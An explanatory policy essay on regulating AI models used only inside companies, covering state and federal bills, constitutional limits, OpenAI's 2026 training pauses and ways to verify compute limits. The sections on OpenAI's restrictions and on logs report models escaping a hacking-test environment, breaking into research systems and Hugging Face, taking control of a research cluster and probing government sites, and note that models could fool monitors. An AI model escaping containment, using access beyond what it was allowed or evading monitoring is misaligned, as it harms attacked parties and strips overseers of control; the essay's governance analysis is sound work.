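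It is unclear how the law applies to a model that a company uses internally but never releases. California and New York attach duties to extensive internal use, but neither state defines "extensive". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. In Europe, the company could argue that the model is still in development. Under the federal bill, the model would not count as deployed because it never left the company.

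The checks come at fixed moments, but the model changes every night. After 90 updates it is 57 per cent more capable than on 1 January:

1.005^90 ≈ 1.57

If a company's nightly updates each change its model by 0.5 per cent, a cap of 50 per cent a year would stop it after 82 nights. But if the company assessed each update separately, none would look important. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice requires a new assessment when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its old safety case no longer holds, which also leaves much to the developer's judgement. The company could also split the model into several versions for different teams, each changing in its own way.

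An increment limit could avoid part of this problem by comparing each version with the last one the regulator approved rather than with the previous night's version. The regulator would still need regular measurements to know when the total change had reached the cap.

Regulators also lack the information to ask for those measurements. California would get a quarterly summary without the test results behind it. New York would know that the company existed, but not that it had this model. Under the federal bill, officials could demand the weights, but only if they knew which company to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator needs facts about a model to show that the law applies, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that. Employees could supply them by reporting the model, and SB 53 protects safety staff who do, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

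The paper describes several remedies without endorsing any of them. A law could apply to any model that does important work or has access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls it. It could also apply once a company uses more than a set amount of computing to run a model. This threshold would be easier to check but wouldn't track danger as closely, since a company can use a lot of computing on harmless work.

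Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it has shown that its internal ones comply. This would let a government use its power over sales to influence what happens inside the company. It would work well for a company that needed a new product to pay for its chips, but badly for one that had decided to use its best models only internally.

### Federal proposals in the United States

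Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Kwon and Casper, it would require developers of very large models to take part in a government evaluation programme. The Department of Energy could request their code, training data and weights. This duty would apply whether or not a company had released its model, if it was developing the model for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which would arguably include automating its own research.

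The bill would bar a noncompliant company from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. So in Kwon and Casper's reading, nothing in the bill could force a company to stop using a model internally. The government could inspect the model if it knew about it, which California cannot do.

A newer bill would go further on release by letting the government block models it judged unsafe. Senate negotiators were drafting it in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. They would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text, and how much power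 the government would have was still under discussion.

The duty of care could influence training, because developers make many design decisions before a model is finished. But Reuters describes only one power to stop a model, and it applies to release. The draft would also override state AI laws. If those included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the United States could lose its only explicit rules on internal models.

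Anthropic's draft is narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which relays a Politico report, independent evaluators would periodically examine each company and its frontier models. They would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found that a model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release.

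The size of the step from one model to the next would not affect whether a model could be sold. A model ten times as capable as its predecessor could go on sale if evaluators found no such danger, while a slightly better one could not if they found it. The draft also provides that no other federal department or agency could suspend a model's "development, deployment or internal use". If Congress adopted this wording, another agency would need a new law before it could enforce an increment limit inside a company. The draft became public in October, about six weeks before Amodei proposed a legal delay on using new models for AI research. A bill that contained both this provision and the delay would need an exception for the delay.

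The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would start by requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This is the proposal most directly concerned with AI research automation. Disclosure wouldn't halt anything, but a government would need to know how much companies relied on AI in research before it could sensibly restrict that use.

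Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the strictest rule. He wants to ban superintelligence and punish developers who violate the ban with up to 20 years in prison, TechSpot reports. The ban would presumably cover training as well as release, so it could stop a company from building a model for its own use. It would cap how capable models can become without limiting how quickly they could advance below that cap.

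Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. The existing federal process, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary and doesn't require a license for development.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress can probably regulate models that a company uses only internally. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let the federal government limit how much wheat an Ohio farmer grew for use on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers grew their own wheat, they would buy less of it and affect the national market. A company that uses its own model instead of hiring engineers or buying software affects national markets in a similar way.

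States have less power than the federal government to limit internal development. If California limited training in a Texas data centre, a company could argue that the state was unconstitutionally regulating business outside its borders, although the Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

The First Amendment's protection of speech could limit both Congress and the states. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did, not what it expressed.

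These cases suggest that a limit on publishing model weights would be the easiest to challenge. Training a model or using it internally looks more like conduct, and the government has more freedom to regulate conduct that only incidentally involves speech. A company could respond that a language model produces speech and that the Constitution protects making speech as well as publishing it. The Supreme Court took the second view of creative work in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about video games.

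A cap on computing power or hacking ability would be easier to defend in court than a cap on, say, how persuasively a model writes about politics, because the government could argue that the first kind is unrelated to the ideas a model expresses. This is a prediction about how courts might reason, since none of these cases concerned AI training.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials who blocked speech in advance to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If a court treated a model's release as speech, Anthropic's draft would fit this rule well, because the government would have to convince a judge before blocking a model. A law that let officials impose a long wait and left the company to sue would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

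Disclosure rules can also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California rule that required online companies to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and report it to the state. The court considered this compelled speech even though the reports went to officials. SB 53 also compels companies to report on risk, but its reports should be easier to defend because they concern weapons, crimes and loss of control rather than content that people post online.

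### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many difficulties with these laws come from deciding what counts as a model and when a company has deployed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead. Their illustrative wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, which could range from simple disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

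Critics of model-based rules argue that a model's properties are a poor guide to when rules should apply. OpenAI's o1-mini did better than many larger models at mathematics and coding, although OpenAI almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations to train it. Automated research adds a further problem. If a regulated model discovers a better design, and the company uses it to train a new model below the regulatory threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether the new model has the same legal status as the first. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

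A combination of models can also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Each might pose little danger alone, but the two could work together inside the company. A company might also use an internal model to trade on financial markets, and the risk would depend partly on the company's other systems and staff.

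Under their approach, a company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new set of tools. Nobody would have to decide when the coding model that improves every night became a new model, or when its testing turned into deployment.

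A legislature could write an increment limit that caps how much the best capability available anywhere in a company, from any model or combination of models, can rise in a year. The limit would then apply equally to public products, internal tools and unfinished versions. This would settle much of the question of which models the limit covers, but inspectors would still need access to the company's systems and a reliable way to measure capability.

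SB 53 already regulates partly at the level of the company, because its size test uses a company's revenue and its safety framework covers the company's procedures. But the law applies only if the company has also started a training run above a fixed size. A test based on research spending would cover a laboratory with no products and little revenue, which SB 53 might miss.

A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to handle this, since banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch. They are more worried about dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. If better algorithms let a company build such a model for $100 million, a rule with a $1 billion threshold would not apply to it, and they admit they don't have a very good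 answer to this.

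## Whether a limit inside a company would hold

A limit on training or internal use works only if the company obeys it or someone catches violations. No government has tried to enforce one. The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which restricted its own training in July and August 2026.

### OpenAI's restrictions

The restrictions began after a security failure in July, when several OpenAI models got out of the environment where the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had never meant to release that model, so a limit on public release would not have covered it.

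On 20 July, a day after a security alert, OpenAI shut down a computing service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. OpenAI had never paused part of its development over safety concerns until then, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

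A second set of limits applied to one model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused only the internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

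Under OpenAI's framework, a model at this level needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it. The Astra limits are therefore a working example of a rule that binds inside a company. The two-week pause was narrower, covering only models intended for deployment, which excluded the model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI dealt with that model separately by locking away its weights. A law worded like the pause would let a company keep training a model by calling it research.

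### Where the computing power went

OpenAI also reported that in the week after 7 August, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59.2 per cent fewer processors than before. Processor use for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

A 17.2 per cent rise can make up for most of a 59.2 per cent fall because the other models were already using about three times as many processors. The three percentages are enough to work out the shares. For every 100 processors in use before the limits, the change looked like this:

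| Models | Before | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The limits cut the computing power used on the restricted model by more than half but reduced the total by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI considers this pattern consistent with substitution, and researchers told colleagues that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

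The July shutdown, by contrast, affected reinforcement learning in general, and the computing power used for it fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. Researchers can respond to a limit on one model by switching to another, but a limit on all frontier training leaves them fewer alternatives. They might still have moved chips to pretraining or to serving customers in July, which OpenAI's figures wouldn't show because they cover only reinforcement learning.

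Some substitution is acceptable under an increment limit. If the aim is to keep the strongest model from getting too far ahead, a rule that takes away 59 per cent of that model's computing power helps achieve it. But the company can then use the freed chips to bring a second model up to the cap, or to look for better algorithms, which would make the next permitted model stronger. A limit on one model can therefore delay a step while making the following one larger. To prevent this, a government would also have to limit research computing, or require the company to use the freed chips for customers or safety work.

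The reassigned chips may also have been less useful than before, since researchers presumably had a reason to use them on Astra. If each one contributed half as much to progress as before, the limits would have reduced the value of this work by almost 9 per cent instead of 2.

One week at one company is weak evidence for any of this. Workloads were still recovering from the July shutdown, so use of the other models might have risen in August even without the limits on Astra. In that case, the 85 per cent figure overstates the substitution. A week is also a short time to reorganise research. Over a year, a company could find better uses for its chips or run out of worthwhile work on weaker models.

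The episode is even weaker evidence about whether a company would obey a limit. OpenAI wanted to secure its research, not slow it down, so moving chips to other models broke no rule and nobody had a reason to hide it. The company also wrote the conditions and decided when it had met them. A government limit would be hardest to enforce when a company disagreed with it and was falling behind a competitor, and neither was true of OpenAI's limits on Astra.

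OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again. This time the pause affected more than training. When it ended, OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A company can evidently keep operating for a few days without using its best models.

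OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, there was no public announcement that one of the world's leading AI companies was again training its strongest models.

### What an outsider could check

How easily an outsider could catch a violation depends on what the limit covers.

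| Limit on | What an outsider could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The launch, by signing up as a customer | Shows nothing about models the company never launches |
| Large training runs | Chips, electricity and records of the run | A company can split a run up or disguise it |
| Research computing | Records of what all the company's chips are doing | Research and customer work can look alike |
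| Staff use of a model | Access logs, interviews and reports from employees | The company keeps the logs, and the purpose of the work matters |

To enforce a limit on the gap between a company's internal and public models, an inspector also has to know how capable the internal model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates assessing an internal model as harder than monitoring released ones, since the company can keep an internal model secret.

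Large training runs are the easiest internal activity to find because of their size. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would then need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A company could make the run less conspicuous by using about 8,000 chips, but it would then take a year. An experiment on a new algorithm might need only a hundred chips for a weekend, and an engineer who asks a forbidden model for advice uses a small part of one machine.

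### Inspections and chip records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical feasibility, classes physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable and notes its long record in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, combines visits with accounts of declared nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The main weaknesses are that inspections take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

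To see how much the second weakness matters, suppose inspectors visit a data centre on 12 random days a year and always recognise a forbidden activity if it is under way. They would miss a 90-day training run about 3 per cent of the time, a two-week run 63 per cent of the time, and a single day of forbidden use 97 per cent of the time. Occasional visits could therefore help enforce a cap on large training runs but would be nearly useless for enforcing a 14-day ban on using a new model in AI research.

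The review also describes a stricter auditing standard meant to detect deliberate deception, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring. The researchers who proposed it concluded that it was not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

Continuous checks would be easier if governments first had companies gather their chips into known facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight sets of proposals, describes measures that could follow. A company might need approval before a large run. Equipment on or near the chips would monitor for forbidden work as it happened, and auditors would later check whether the company had described its runs truthfully. Some chips could also have built-in limits on what they can do.

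Some kinds of verification are further along than others. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that the US government could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. The checks would establish where a chip is, who is using it, and whether the use is permitted. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they could also help monitor future international agreements. For a limit on an American developer, the first two checks matter less than the third. OpenAI, for example, is known to have a great many chips, and the difficulty is finding out what it does with them.

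One way to find out is to record the data that passes in and out of a cluster of chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for doing this. The records would give an inspector raw evidence of how a company had used its computing power, but someone would still have to compare them with the company's declarations and the law to decide whether the use was allowed.

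That comparison has to separate training from inference, which is difficult with reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks. On a chip, this can look very similar to answering customers. The company may also try to disguise its work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people, or the AI models themselves, could trick the software that classifies workloads, much as users trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards.

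The same paper considers how to check restrictions on research itself. Software could review a company's code to confirm that all its algorithms were either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, without showing the code to a human inspector. Inspectors could also examine training data, for example by running a detector on the data if a rule limited the use of AI-written text. But first they would have to establish that the company had trained its model on the data it handed over, and the methods for proving this need more research.

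If nobody trusts any of these checks, a crude alternative is for countries to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power, as *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests. This would be much easier to verify than a rule that separates permitted from forbidden computing. But it would also end the income and benefits from serving customers, so few governments would accept it for long. Better monitoring matters partly because it lets a company obey a limit without shutting down its whole business.

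### Logs and whistleblowers

A limit on staff use is hard to verify by monitoring chips, but many people would know about a violation. If a company told its researchers to use a forbidden model, hundreds of them might see the instruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up whistleblower programmes in less than a year. It suggests guaranteeing asylum and providing reporting channels that work even under heavy state surveillance. It also proposes that inspectors interview people who work on AI development.

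Whistleblowers could also help expose secret training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that even intelligence agencies may struggle to find a hidden project. The draft agreement relies partly on people inside such a project worrying about what they are building. The chance that one of them will talk may also deter a company or government from starting one.

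Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's cooperation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. This is encouraging for a limit between governments but less relevant to a domestic law, since a country would normally use inspectors and courts against its own companies, not spies.

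Employees can only report what they notice, and the Hugging Face incident suggests they may not notice enough. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp how far the behaviour had gone, and the attack on Hugging Face began days later. Reuters also reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. A company could therefore break a limit on internal use without any manager deciding to.

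Automation will make this harder. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers, and if agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to see a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers a partial substitute, in which AI systems that work on algorithms would keep logs of what they do and observe, and a trusted inspector could read them. The logs would have to be stored where the agents couldn't tamper with them. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, and logs stored on a system the agents controlled would be weak evidence.

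OpenAI now has a procedure for quickly pausing worrying activity. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A regulator could ask for copies of these alerts and of the decisions that followed. It would then know how often the company's own limits had failed, except where the monitoring missed the activity.

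### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Even with good inspections, a company is more likely to obey a limit if it expects its competitors to obey it too. This is the concern behind Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July 2026.

The letter warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need the option to slow down, but competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone, and the tools for doing it together don't exist. The signatories want the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

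The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It contains no cap, waiting period or date, and doesn't choose between limiting training and limiting internal use. It describes the new tools as building on existing work to monitor frontier model releases, which suggests its signatories think release is only part of the problem. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wants to begin with more openness inside the United States about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress.

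Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but support among their employees was less widespread than the list of famous names suggests. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count from the day the letter appeared, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI seems to have signed, and Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival companies' talk of doom on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter. An agreement among the companies that support the idea would therefore leave out some of their competitors.

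Critics also questioned the signatories' sincerity. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep new competitors out. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter was not purely an appeal from worried staff.

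Sinofsky is right about what the companies can do. OpenAI stopped some of its training about a week before the letter appeared, and again in September. Anthropic could extend its 14-day wait to 90 days. But the letter is about a longer slowdown, and a company that stopped for a year would probably fall behind without stopping anyone else. Competition law could also prevent companies from privately arranging a joint slowdown, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed. That gives them a real reason to involve the government, but it doesn't excuse them from easier steps they could take alone, such as reporting what their internal models can do.

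Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, considers pauses like OpenAI's far too little. He told Axios that people who want to stay in charge of their civilisation need more than a "unilateral temporary pause", and called on governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In that situation, a promise to slow down is worthless unless someone punishes those who break it. Anthropic's stated position is more hopeful, because the company expects it would slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company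 took this position, reliable checks might be enough without heavy penalties.

How reliable detection would have to be depends on the reward for cheating. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 3 to a company, secretly racing ahead is worth 4, and getting caught is worth nothing. Cheating is worthwhile only if the company expects to escape detection more than three times out of four, so an inspector who catches a quarter of violations can deter it. If racing ahead is worth 12, the inspector has to catch three-quarters of them. Recursive self-improvement would raise the reward, because a company that cheated for a few months might gain a lead that nobody could close. It would also make violations harder to detect if they consisted of research on ordinary numbers of chips. A limit might therefore hold fairly well today but fail when it was most needed.

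### Foreign developers

A national limit avoids some of the detection problems. The US government could give inspectors a legal right to enter OpenAI's data centres, demand its records and question its staff under oath, but it couldn't do any of this to a developer in China. When the letter appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves.

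How long the American lead would last under a national limit depends on the size of that lead and on how much foreign progress relies on American progress. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and a US law halves their pace. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would catch up after 16 months. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, as Kokotajlo has argued. If the American slowdown also slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, catching up would take 32 months. Tighter controls on chip exports could delay it further, while the open release of strong American models would speed it up.

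These calculations favour a temporary limit over a permanent one. A country with an eight-month lead can reasonably give up some of it, provided developers actually use the time for safety work. A national increment limit with no end date would eventually leave the strongest models in the hands of developers it doesn't cover, and the pressure to repeal it would grow as those developers caught up.

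President Trump has rejected even a temporary slowdown. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. He had just met Xi Jinping in Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold AI talks in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The channel could help if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese company or the reverse, but it doesn't limit what either country trains or uses, or let either inspect the other.

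An agreement on increment limits would need such inspections. Neither the Chinese nor the American government would have reason to believe the other's assurance that a company, such as Anthropic in the American case, was keeping a new model out of its research. Each would want evidence from inside the other's data centres, without revealing its own algorithms or having to trust the other's chips. The two governments could probably agree first on how to count large training runs. Verifying what researchers do with a finished model would require much more access than either has offered so far.
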